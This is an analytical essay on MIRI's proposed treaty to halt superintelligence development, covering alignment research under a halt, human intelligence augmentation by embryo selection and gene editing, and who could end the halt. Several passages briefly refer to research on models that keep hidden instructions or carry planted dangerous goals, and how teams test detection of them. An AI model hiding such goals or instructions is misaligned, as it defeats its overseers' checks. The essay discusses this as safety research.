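### What alignment researchers could still do

The Agreement's article restricting research covers only work that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make compliance harder to verify. It does not mention alignment, so most alignment research would presumably stay legal.

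Researchers could keep studying existing models, including the largest. Interpretability work, for example, doesn't involve training the model. The largest models need more than 16 H100s, so some of this work would have to happen in monitored facilities. If those models could automate AI research, access to them would probably be even tighter.

Experiments using up to 10²² FLOP would need no approval. That is enough to train a model with a billion weights on about 1.7 trillion tokens, or to fine-tune one with a trillion active weights on about 1.7 billion tokens. Researchers could train hundreds of small models with deliberate flaws and see which methods detect the flaws. An experiment like Anthropic's from January 2024, in which a model learned to keep secret instructions, would probably also fit within this limit.

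Researchers would need approval for bigger experiments. Scher and colleagues include safety evaluations among the projects the CTB could exempt from the training limits. Without an exemption, researchers would have to keep to the approved list of methods. This would be inconvenient, because a new way to instil good goals is also a new training method. They could try it on small models, but would have to get it onto the list before testing it on medium-sized ones.

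Purely theoretical work needs hardly any computation, so it might be the research best suited to a halt. Reed's interviewee points out that experiments on frontier models can only test systems that fall short of superintelligence. The interview describes plans for Resolution, a project that would use theory to complement such experiments. But theory can also be dangerous, because an account of intelligence good enough to show how to align a mind might also show how to build one with few resources. MIRI kept most of its results private in the late 2010s partly for that reason.

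Officials would often find it hard to tell alignment research from capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, began largely as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. An official who feared approving the wrong project would have good reason to ban borderline work rather than let it continue under supervision.

### Whether more years are enough

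The commenter who questioned the need for decades also thought banning AI research was a mistake, because a ban would greatly slow work on alignment. Besides time, that work needs talented people, money, computing power and stronger models, which can serve as both research assistants and experimental subjects. The commenter wanted MIRI to say how much it values an extra year by itself, compared with an extra year in which researchers have smarter AI systems to study.

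The answer depends on how much of the work people can share out. Suppose alignment takes *W* person-years of work that researchers can do in parallel, plus *S* years of thinking in which each idea depends on the one before. With *N* researchers, the whole effort takes

*S* + *W*/*N* years.

Suppose *W* is 2,000. If *S* is 20, increasing researchers from 200 to 2,000 shortens the effort only from 30 years to 21. If *S* is 2, the same increase shortens it from 12 years to 3. MIRI seems to expect *S* to be large, since it draws a comparison with neural networks, where a very simple improvement took decades to catch on. The commenter could reply that better AI assistants might reduce *S* too, by suggesting and testing ideas faster than people can. Nobody has a good estimate of *W* or *S*.

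Even so, the objection doesn't show that alignment researchers would be better off without a halt. If ASI would otherwise arrive in five years, a twenty-year halt with research at half speed would still provide ten years' worth of progress. Researchers would be worse off only if the research ban cut their pace to less than a quarter of normal. The objection is a stronger argument for what the commenter preferred, a slowdown in which people keep building models that they can study safely.

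Another participant replied that the international body would control most of these limits. If a safety team at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could not continue without a large amount of computing power, it could ask the body for more. Independent researchers could confirm that the team had no alternative, and the body could commission a data centre for it. On this view, central control of AI should come first, and researchers should have to justify access to more resources as an exception.

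The Agreement gives this reply some support. Besides the exceptions for safety evaluations, Scher and colleagues let the CTB's research division change which research is forbidden when researchers ask it to. But the United States and China could each veto the CTB's decisions. Chinese officials might well suspect that an American request to train a very large model for alignment research was a way to continue frontier development, and American officials would suspect the same of a Chinese request.

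MIRI doubted a government crash programme because few people can spot a fatal flaw, and the independent panel would face the same difficulty. If MIRI is right about the field, a panel drawn from it could approve an expensive and dangerous experiment that taught people little. Petitions seem a reasonable way to get a bit more computing power for a well-defined test, but not to decide whether to build a much stronger model.

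Another reply in the discussion was that the argument over stronger models may not matter much, because a deal would take at least a year to reach, and more likely three or longer. By then companies would have built about as much as was safe anyway. Researchers would start the halt with powerful models and could learn to use them better without making them fundamentally smarter. The rapid progress of 2026 makes this more plausible, but it also makes those models riskier to use.

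During a halt, alignment researchers may find money and talent easier to get than new models. In the staged path to the Agreement, governments would fund international safety research from the first stage and invest in shared research infrastructure by the third. A halt would also free many skilled people. If a tenth of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies moved to alignment, the field would gain 500 experienced researchers. But AI companies pay for much of today's alignment research, and they might pay for less of it if they had no new models to make safe. Governments would have to replace any lost funding as well as provide more.

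### How the research itself would have to change

More money and people would not help much if they went to the wrong problems, and MIRI's plans give little detail on how to choose the right ones. Scher and colleagues put alignment research first among the tasks of their fifth stage, "Solving for ASI", but do not say which research to fund, who should choose it or how to recognise progress. Their team has written much more about enforcement. From November 2025 to September 2026, the posts on MIRI's technical governance blog were mainly about verification, limits on computing and possible violations.

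In general terms, Bourgon wants a radically better understanding of how an AI system reasons and what goals it has picked up. He thinks everything would be a lot easier if people could build AI systems in a way they understood.

MIRI tried something like this itself when it looked for an alternative to gradient descent. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone who appears to be on the staff still called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", while admitting that it produced essentially nothing. The same person concluded that a project has a chance only if it has an owner with a clear and ambitious vision. That is decent advice for running a project, although MIRI's own project presumably had such an owner. The advice doesn't help a government choose between two confident researchers with incompatible visions.

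The Agreement might even forbid a second attempt. Its restrictions cover machine learning and any other approach that could lead to ASI, and looking for capable AI that people can understand still means looking for a new way to build capable AI. The CTB could let such a project continue under supervision and keep its results secret. If MIRI believes that alignment needs a fundamentally different kind of AI, it should explain how that work would proceed under its own treaty.

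A halt would improve researchers' incentives somewhat. Companies would no longer need a safety result in time for the next release, or profit from a weak one that made the release look safe. Researchers could spend ten years on a question without worrying that the next generation of models would make their work irrelevant. But universities would still reward publishable papers, and funders would still prefer projects that seem to be succeeding. Those pressures are a large part of what Yudkowsky complains about.

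MIRI is more definite about making researchers smarter than about changing the field. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that a halt doesn't need to last indefinitely, because biotechnology is maturing too. MIRI hopes biotechnology could make people smart enough to solve alignment before the halt ends.

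## Making humans smarter as a way out of the halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people are not clever enough to align an ASI and should first produce people who are. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they think people "should not be attempting technical alignment" until they are cleverer. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky shortened his advice to "back off and augment". Human intelligence augmentation means raising human cognitive ability by genetic, neural or computational means.

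MIRI as a whole has not adopted this way out of a halt. According to the update, people there have "different levels of hope" about it, and Scher and colleagues put alignment research first when they sketched a path from a halt to safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the idea in Chapter 13 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and develop it in the book's online supplement. Of the many paths that don't rely on AI, they call it "the one we currently think holds the most promise", but they consider it very uncertain. They ask people who dislike it to support a halt anyway.

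### Alchemists and Einstein

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who believed they were learning to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that they weren't. Since a first mistake with ASI could be fatal, they want researchers who expect an idea to work only when it will. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, as evidence that a human brain can come close to that standard. People "one or two steps" past Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and allow for them.

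Many AI researchers would rather have an AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned", because even the smartest have much the same basic motives as everyone else. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which invites biotechnologists to get in touch, suggests that smarter people might also help without solving alignment, by designing better treaties or by speeding up medicine so much that there would be less reason to rush toward ASI.

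Soares also considers regulators. The 2024 update warns that they may find it hard to tell when AI development can safely resume, and argues that enhancing human intelligence carries far lower risks and has much clearer criteria for success. A failed attempt at enhancement would harm some people rather than everyone. An official who can't follow a theory of machine goals can still check whether an enhanced child is healthy and whether, as an adult, they solve problems that no one else has solved.

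This advantage applies to only half of the plan. Tests could show that someone is brilliant, but not that their design for an ASI is safe. Officials would still have to decide whether to build it, and they would have even less chance of following the argument. The advantage is larger if people are in no hurry to build ASI afterwards. MIRI's update suggests that enhanced or emulated humans could provide many of the near-term benefits people want from an aligned AGI.

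In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, proposes a more specific target than "one or two steps beyond Einstein". His target is many people seven standard deviations above the average. IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points, so this means an IQ of about 205. Roughly one person in a trillion would reach that by chance, and no existing test could measure it. Benson-Tilsen chose the figure on the assumption that alignment involves philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve within some decades. That assumption would fit a target of five or nine standard deviations equally well, but the figure gives a sense of scale.

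### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one of the resulting embryos to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases. Intelligence depends on many thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so companies add up these effects to give each embryo a polygenic score. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

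The expected gain over the average embryo is roughly

gain ≈ 15 × *E*(*n*) × √(*R*²/2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the score explains. *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, and reflects how far the best of *n* embryos stands out. The formula halves *R*² because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between siblings. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is

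15 × 1.54 × √0.05 ≈ 5 points.

The table gives the gain in IQ points for other cases.

| Embryos | *R*² = 4.3% | *R*² = 10% | *R*² = 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 13.9 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) checked a similar model against embryos simulated from real people's genomes. Its score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. The highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 points, and the highest-scoring of five, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5. Individual results would vary much more. Even if a better score raised the expected IQ to 106, the child would have about a one-in-four chance of falling below 100. In the study's sample of large families with grown children, the child with the highest score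 for height was the tallest in only a quarter of families, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

Scores have improved since then. The developers of one commercial score report that it explains 16.4% of the variation in results on a short British reasoning test. After they compare siblings and correct for the test's unreliability, their figures imply a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos. They kept their algorithm secret, so outsiders can't verify its accuracy. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, who is more sceptical, calculates in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even the best possible score built from common variants would gain about 6 points, which is less than the 8 points by which one person's results typically differ on two tests a month apart. Most of the small gap between the two estimates comes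 from the correction for unreliable tests.

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, advertises predictions of intelligence along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, 2026). Its model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos (Radar Digital, *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*). If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, as it appears to be, the best embryo would again be only about 7 points above the average. Patients also lose embryos to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage. Gwern's *Embryo selection* allowed for these losses and estimated gains of less than one point with an earlier genetic score.

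A small rise in average IQ can multiply the number of people with very high scores. If IQ stayed normally distributed, an extra 5 points for each of a million children would raise the number above 160 from about 30 to about 120. That might be good for science, but probably none of them would come near 205.

### Rewriting the genome

Embryo selection limits parents to the embryos they produce. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of cells that will give rise to one, so the change reaches every cell of the child and the child's descendants. *How to Make Superbabies* (Denecke and Korpan, 2025) estimates that 500 edits would raise IQ by about 50 points. Choosing the best of 500 embryos would raise it by about 12.

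Nobody can yet make 500 edits in an embryo. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies in 2018, put editing tools directly into early embryos. That leaves about a day before the cells divide, and too many editors at once will kill the cell. Denecke and Korpan think about five edits are feasible this way. To make hundreds, they would edit stem cells in a dish, discard any with errors, grow the rest, repeat, and then turn a cell into an embryo. Stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole organism soon after they are removed from an embryo. In December 2023, Sergiy Velychko and collaborators described a way to make more capable ones, and Denecke and Korpan hope it will work in primates as well as the early data suggest. Denecke's judgement may not be neutral, since the two have a company in this field.

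Benson-Tilsen would also consider breeding cells without editing them. When the body makes sperm and eggs, it shuffles chromosomes. If scientists could induce this shuffling in a dish, they could pick the best cells, combine them and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could move the polygenic score by ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. If the score explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, the gain in IQ itself is

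10 × √(1/9) ≈ 3.3 standard deviations,

or about 50 points. The main obstacle is epigenetic. Sperm and eggs carry chemical marks that control which genes an embryo uses. Cells grown in a dish have the wrong marks, and scientists don't fully understand the right ones or how to produce them.

Both estimates of 50 points assume that the variants' effects keep adding up beyond the range anyone has observed. In 2023, Denecke and Korpan used the same assumption to calculate that a genome with a predicted IQ of about 900 is possible, though they did not expect a person with that genome to have that IQ. They point out that breeders have increased the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by combining existing variants. This is good evidence that large changes are possible, but the breeders had many generations to weed out failures, and modern chickens are not especially healthy.

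A fifty-point gain is also less than MIRI needs. It would give average parents a child with an IQ of about 150, and plenty of living scientists are at least that clever. To reach 205, researchers would have to start with exceptionally gifted parents or develop much better scores.

For now, companies that edit embryos are mostly trying to prevent disease. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to prove it can safely repair disease-causing genes, and in September 2026 it was still testing its technology on cells (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that no approved genetic therapy had involved germline editing, although several startups hoped to optimise children's genes, including for intelligence.

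### Changing adult brains

Editing the brains of adult researchers would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Denecke and Korpan proposed this in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023). They would inject tiny bubbles of fat that carry instructions for making a gene editor, much as some COVID vaccines carry instructions for making a piece of the virus. The bubbles would have to get past the liver, cross the blood-brain barrier, and reach most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells. The newest editors change DNA without cutting both strands, so they make far fewer errors than the original CRISPR tool.

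The two assumed that half of the edits would succeed in an average cell, and that a variant would have half its usual effect in an adult because many genes act mainly while the brain develops. They could reach about 90% of the variants with current editors, and they made small deductions for unsafe targets and side effects. Multiplying these factors gives

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.21.

Edits that would add 30 IQ points in an embryo would therefore add about 6 in an adult. Denecke and Korpan hoped for more than 100 points from 2,500 edits if they could train their predictor on three million people instead of 135,000.

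That proposal is the fastest genetic route but currently one of the least plausible. Korpan now considers it "very overly optimistic". It would need big breakthroughs in both editing and delivery, and a reader who manages a cell therapy laboratory raised the delivery problem when the proposal first appeared. Korpan doubts that a small project can make much progress on either but still wants a huge project to try. Korpan also thinks germline engineering is quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

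Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to read signals from neurons and send signals back. People with paralysis have used them to control computers, which restores a lost ability but doesn't improve reasoning. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a link to a computer would help much with hard thinking, because nobody knows how to write a program that would usefully transform the brain's signals. Extra links between distant parts of one brain, or between two people's brains, look more promising. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen estimated that a major effect within one brain would take more than a million connections. Implants at the time had fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded.

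Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such implants to let people compete with an ASI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they imagine a person who controls ten computers by thought, and an AI that does the same thing ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. The copy could think faster than a person, and researchers could inspect it, duplicate it and test improvements. By 2024, scientists had mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Benson-Tilsen writes that scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know little about processes that take more than about five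 seconds, and that thinking depends on those too.

Emulation offers the largest possible gain, because a skull would no longer limit the size of the brain. It also most resembles the danger it is meant to avert. Scientists who partly succeeded might learn enough to build an AGI. The emulated brain might also have distorted values, because the deep brain structures most involved in motivation are especially varied and hard to model. The Agreement restricts any approach that could lead to ASI, and a fast, improvable digital mind would seem to qualify. Governments would need to write an exception for emulation, then guard the project about as closely as they would an AI.

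### Thirty-one years

Suppose germline engineering works by the fifth year of a halt, and parents conceive the first large group of children that year. The children turn 25 after

5 + 0.75 + 25 ≈ 31 years.

They would then have to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares want many such researchers to have "years or decades" for the work. If it took ten years, the halt would end in about year 41. If the technology took fifteen years to develop, which fits Korpan's estimate of a couple of decades, the halt would last about 51 years. Bourgon expects an agreement to hold for perhaps 10 or 20 years, and in year 20 the oldest of these children would be 14 on the shorter timeline.

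Some people do original work before they are 25, and enhanced children might start even younger. But if they started at 18, that would still be in about year 24. The Agreement allows specialised AI for biology, which could speed up the laboratory work but not the time the children take to grow up.

Critics therefore object that ASI will arrive long before these children can help. An online *FAQ* on this question replies that nobody has made a convincing case for more than 80% confidence in AGI within 15 years. After the AI progress of 2026, that is a weak reason to count on a long wait. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply, that augmentation depends on a halt. They write that augmentation is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that enhanced researchers probably couldn't win a race against AI companies.

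On funding, the *FAQ* argues more usefully that if everyone neglects the research because AGI seems close, the technology won't be ready when somebody needs it. Each year of progress before a halt shortens the wait during it by a year. Having the technology ready on the first day would move the arrival of the first 25-year-olds up to year 26. That is still a long wait, but early research is probably the cheapest way to shorten it.

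### Whether smarter people would be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares see no serious "human alignment problem" in modest enhancement, because enhanced people would have essentially the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. But they take seriously the risk that a small, brilliant group would seize power. They would raise intelligence slowly, choose visibly altruistic people and put them in a well-designed institution. They think this would be difficult but much more manageable than controlling an ASI.

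This argument is convincing for people slightly cleverer than Einstein, but less so for people seven standard deviations above the average, because nobody has ever observed such a person. The plan requires making people smart enough to solve a problem nobody has solved, while leaving their human motives intact, and no evidence shows that any one level of enhancement would do both. Ordinary human motives aren't always reassuring, either. Von Neumann, one of the two models for the enhanced researchers, reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

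An institution could select kind people from the enhanced adults, but the others would still exist, and some might prefer to build AI. Nobody could make any of them work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen strongly supports augmentation, but wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* about how it might increase the danger. A halt would reduce this risk while it lasted, although a few very clever people might be the most likely to find a way to build AI with little computation.

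Uploading human minds is more worrying. In the discussion of MIRI's 2024 update, one reader argued that an upload of even the kindest person could accidentally destroy humanity after running at superhuman speed for what felt like millions of years. Another suggested uploading many different people and improving them slowly together, so that none got far ahead of the rest. The first reader doubted that ordinary people could control such a group.

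Side effects could also harm the children themselves. Carmi Lab warned in 2019 that genetic tendencies toward higher IQ correlate with higher risks of autism and anorexia. The developers of the newer commercial score found no increase in autistic symptoms among children with high scores, and somewhat fewer symptoms of several other kinds. That is reassuring about naturally occurring differences, but it is little evidence about someone with hundreds of edits.

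### Whether alignment lacks intelligence

The example of the alchemists is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Few people have ever been smarter than Isaac Newton, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Later chemists of ordinary talent avoided his mistake because they had inherited better experiments and concepts. If alignment is similar, it may need better experiments and concepts more than it needs smarter researchers.

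Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody can repeat the decisive experiment with an ASI, so researchers have to rely more on reasoning. That seems right, but a higher IQ wouldn't necessarily make people good judges of their own ideas when nothing corrects them. Genetic scores are based partly on quick tests, such as a 13-question British one that takes a few minutes. Benson-Tilsen concedes that IQ is a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though a sufficient one, and in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) admits to favouring augmentation partly because "Yudkowsky says so".

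Governments could start testing this idea without waiting thirty years. About 8,000 people alive today are one in a million for ability, and most of them have presumably never worked on alignment. Governments could try to recruit a few dozen of them in the first year of a halt. If these recruits made no more progress than anyone else, that would be some evidence that more intelligence of the ordinary kind is not enough, though it would not rule out success at a much higher level of intelligence.

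Telling people to wait for their successors could also do harm. Yudkowsky told one questioner that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". Another reader replied that this advice could damage the small theoretical field that MIRI founded, since newcomers to a science normally learn from their predecessors.

### Eugenics, consent and inequality

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* treats the book's proposal as a revival of eugenics. Early twentieth-century eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and their ideas led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. Parents who freely choose an embryo are doing something very different, but MIRI's purpose would require a large, organised programme to produce children for a task that others have chosen, which is closer to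 what critics fear. Children can't consent to this, as Benson-Tilsen acknowledges.

Access would be unequal as well. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) notes that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public funding could reduce that gap, but it wouldn't make the genetic scores work equally well for everyone. Most scores are based on data from people of European ancestry, and the commercial score had only 66% of its usual effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans.

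Doctors are not ready to help on a large scale. Professional organisations have called selection for smarter children premature and reckless, although scientists are divided (Porneso 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Clinics do not offer polygenic screening as standard care, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026). Many countries ban heritable gene editing. Denecke and Korpan blame the shortage of data on a taboo against research into the genetics of intelligence. In 2023 they counted about 130,000 people with both a genome and an intelligence score, compared with more than three million with a genome and a record of their years of education.

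Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan raises ethical problems, but they would weigh these against the risk of extinction. They also want to postpone the debate over augmentation, because people can agree to shut down frontier AI development first and decide later whether augmentation should be illegal or subsidised. Postponing the debate probably makes a halt easier to agree on, but it also delays research that already seems too slow. If a government later banned germline engineering, it would be left mainly with ordinary alignment research, in which Yudkowsky and Soares have very little faith.

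## Who would end the halt, and on what evidence

Whether ordinary or enhanced researchers solve alignment, somebody will have to judge that it is solved and let developers go ahead. MIRI wants this to happen, and wrote in its January 2024 strategy update that never developing ASI would be "an enormous tragedy."

Some of MIRI's allies want a longer or permanent halt. One reader who welcomed the update hoped to prevent smarter-than-human AI until people had outgrown war, which the reader expected to take at least a hundred years and perhaps forever. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. If such allies helped bring about a halt, they might oppose ending it regardless of what researchers had learned.

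### What MIRI has said would end the halt

In the 2024 update, MIRI wanted progress to stop until humanity's knowledge and its "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena" had drastically changed. People would also need to be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless users. Justified confidence is a demanding condition because researchers might find a method that works and still lack good reasons to trust it.

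Scher and colleagues are more specific. They write that the conditions for lifting restrictions "may include":

- an alignment field that has been solving alignment-related problems for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on an ASI
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

Governments might also insist on progress against unemployment, concentrated power and international instability. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate.

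This list comes from their explanation of the Agreement, and nothing like it appears in the fifteen articles. Article I unconditionally forbids members to build ASI "by any means", and Article XV gives the Agreement unlimited duration. The only hint that the halt might end is in the preamble, where members affirm the need to prevent ASI "under present conditions". MIRI's shorter summary of May 2026 leaves out the exit conditions.

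### How the rules could change

The CTB could loosen the halt gradually. It could raise the limits on training, add techniques to the approved list, reclassify banned research as supervised, or exempt particular projects. The United States and China could each veto any of these changes. Developers would need several of them together, because a higher limit would help little while the best methods remain illegal. American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve each monitored training run in writing.

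Article I would still forbid ASI no matter how far the CTB raised the limits. The Executive Council would have to amend the Agreement to permit it. The council would send the proposed amendment to every member country with an explanation, but only the council's members would have to agree. Other countries could suggest amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject.

All members would meet every three years to assess whether the Agreement was serving its purposes. Scher and colleagues adapted this from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years, and they think AI may need even shorter intervals. The review conference could not change anything, and the Agreement would continue even if the conference reached no conclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a stronger provision, under which it took effect in 1970 for only 25 years. Its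 members therefore had to decide in 1995 whether to keep it, and they extended it indefinitely. A similar clause would force governments to consider the exit conditions on a fixed date, but it would also let the halt expire because of an unrelated dispute.

A country could also withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the same wording but requires only 90 days. During the notice period, the departing country would have to put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under council-approved control or disable them. After it left, other countries could still use force against it if it tried to build ASI. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for such strict terms.

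### What follows from unanimity

As long as the council has only two members, the United States and China would decide when the world builds a superintelligence. Other countries would have no vote, even though they would have put their chips under inspection. If they thought the two were resuming development too soon, they could protest or leave, but they would lose their large clusters if they left.

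Either power could also prolong the halt by refusing to amend it. Scher and colleagues want this, because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But a government might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. It might hold out for a larger share of the global development project, or be content that its rival cannot pull ahead.

Either power could end the halt by leaving, since the other would be unlikely to stand still while its rival trained new models. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the years in which the two would consent to lifting the halt, and *l*₁ and *l*₂ the years in which each would rather leave than wait any longer. The halt ends in year

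min(max(*c*₁, *c*₂), *l*₁, *l*₂).

Each country can block the end of the halt only for as long as the other is willing to wait. For example, if the United States is ready to resume in year 15 and China in year 25, but the United States will wait only until year 20, the halt ends in year 20, five years before China thinks resuming is safe.

The terms of withdrawal should make leaving less attractive, but it is hard to imagine who would collect a departing superpower's chips. In the online discussion of the Agreement, one reader called these terms "undercooked" and asked what superpower would give up power it could never take back. Someone replying on behalf of the Technical Governance Team admitted to having little confidence in the details, but argued that worried leaders would mostly compare membership, which brings access to AI chips, with the risk that the coalition would disrupt their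 projects. This argument is good for most countries but much weaker for the two that would lead the coalition.

Scher and colleagues mention some stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two powers could install kill switches in each other's data centres. They could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence, or put the most important data centres in third countries.

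Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives a reason to doubt the kill switches. It criticises a similar threat in Plan A, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project to slow development and delay superintelligence until 2040 (described in Axios' *First look*, 2026). If the United States broke the deal, China could trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres, which would certainly do enormous harm to its own citizens, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Destroying both countries' data centres wouldn't even help China catch up, since the United States would already be ahead and could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere first.

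This objection is less serious for MIRI's halt than for Plan A. Neither country would have spent the previous years training stronger models, so a country that broke out of the halt would have a smaller lead, and losing its chips would hurt it more. China would still have to be willing to lose its own chips.

Unanimity also affects how often the council would make mistakes. Suppose that once building ASI is safe, each council member has a 70% chance of recognising this at each review. Before then, each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing it is safe. If the members judge independently, all *n* of them will say yes with probability 0.7*ⁿ* when it is safe and 0.1*ⁿ* when it is not. The table gives the results for reviews every three years.

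| Council members | All agree when it is safe | Average wait once it is safe | All agree when it is not safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 4 years | 10% |
| 2 | 49% | 6 years | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 18 years | 0.001% |

Each country that joined the council would therefore make a fatal mistake less likely and a needless delay longer. But governments would not judge independently, because they would read the same papers and listen to many of the same scientists. The quality of that evidence therefore matters more than the number of governments that have to sign. If two members judged independently and each was wrong 10% of the time, the chance that they would mistakenly agree to end the halt at least once in ten reviews would be about 10%. If both always followed the same expert panel, and the panel was wrong 10% of the time, the chance would be 65%.

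### Whether there is a criterion

Critics who say that MIRI has no credible plan for ending the halt may mean that it names no criterion for ending it, that no official could tell when the criterion had been met, or that nobody is doing work that would meet it. MIRI needs a different answer to each objection.

MIRI names criteria for ending the halt, but they are vague. Scher and colleagues guess at many other numbers, such as a limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, but they don't estimate how many years of success the alignment field would need or how many researchers would make a consensus.

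Some vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody can specify how to test a theory that doesn't exist yet. But negotiators could still agree on who makes the case for resuming, who looks for flaws in it, and whether scientists outside the two governments may see it. The CTB would have divisions for chips, research controls, intelligence and law, among others, but none to judge whether anyone could build ASI safely. Its technical reviewers would test models trained within the limits, mainly to find out whether the limits needed to change. The director-general could easily fill this gap by creating a new division.

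Scher and colleagues also recognise that leaders might end the halt before anyone had met the conditions. Leaders might come to fear that a secret project would build ASI anyway, and prefer to build it themselves. Let *p* be the chance that an ASI built openly today would be catastrophic, and *d* the amount by which another year of research would reduce that chance. Let *s* be the chance that a secret project succeeds during that year, and assume that its ASI would certainly be catastrophic. Waiting a year is safer if

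*s* + (1 − *s*)(*p* − *d*) < *p*,

which for small values means roughly *d* > *s*(1 − *p*).

If *s* is 1% and *p* is 20%, research has to reduce the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points a year to justify waiting. If *p* is 90%, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough. So two governments could agree on how fast research was reducing the risk and still disagree on whether to resume, because one started out more pessimistic. A government that also counted the benefits of ASI would resume sooner than this rule suggests.

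### Whether officials could tell

MIRI has warned that regulators might not recognise when it is safe to resume. Officials could check some of the conditions fairly well, since inspectors could visit the global project, test its security and count its chips. The two conditions about alignment would be much harder to check.

A long record of success would come from existing models and from small new ones. Suppose one team hides a dangerous goal in each of 300 small models, and a second team finds all 300. By a standard statistical rule, the method's true failure rate on models of this kind is then very probably below 1% (3/300). But MIRI argues that success with weak systems reveals little about a system strong enough to take over. If so, even a thousand such results might not be enough. Either the record that Scher and colleagues ask for is weak evidence, or MIRI underrates this kind of evidence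 when companies offer it today.

If a theory correctly predicted, before anyone trained a new kind of model, which goals it would develop, that would be better evidence for officials than a long list of faults found and fixed. They would still have to extend the theory to a system that nobody had tested.

Consensus is easier to measure, but someone has to decide whose agreement counts. The halt might never end if both Yudkowsky and a relative optimist like MacAskill had to agree, but if a simple majority were enough, it could end long before MIRI was satisfied.

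MIRI might not support a halt indefinitely. Someone replying for MIRI in the comments on the update promised that if alignment made real, major progress, they would acknowledge it as a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. That is to MIRI's credit, but officials would still need to know whether the progress was real. Another commenter wanted the pause to last until there was a global consensus to proceed and voters had accepted the remaining risk. People who might die have a strong claim to be asked, and votes are easy to count, but a vote would only show how much risk people were willing to take, not how large the risk was.

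This is the most serious of the three complaints, and MIRI has no good answer to it beyond the hope that enhanced humans would judge better. It applies just as much to companies that intend to build ASI without a halt, because they will also have to decide whether their methods are good enough, with less time and strong commercial reasons to say yes.

### Whether any work would get there

The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research may be unable to flourish during a halt, because it is almost inseparable from capabilities work. As evidence, it treats the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and the occasional toy experiment. The essay describes the results as pretty bad.

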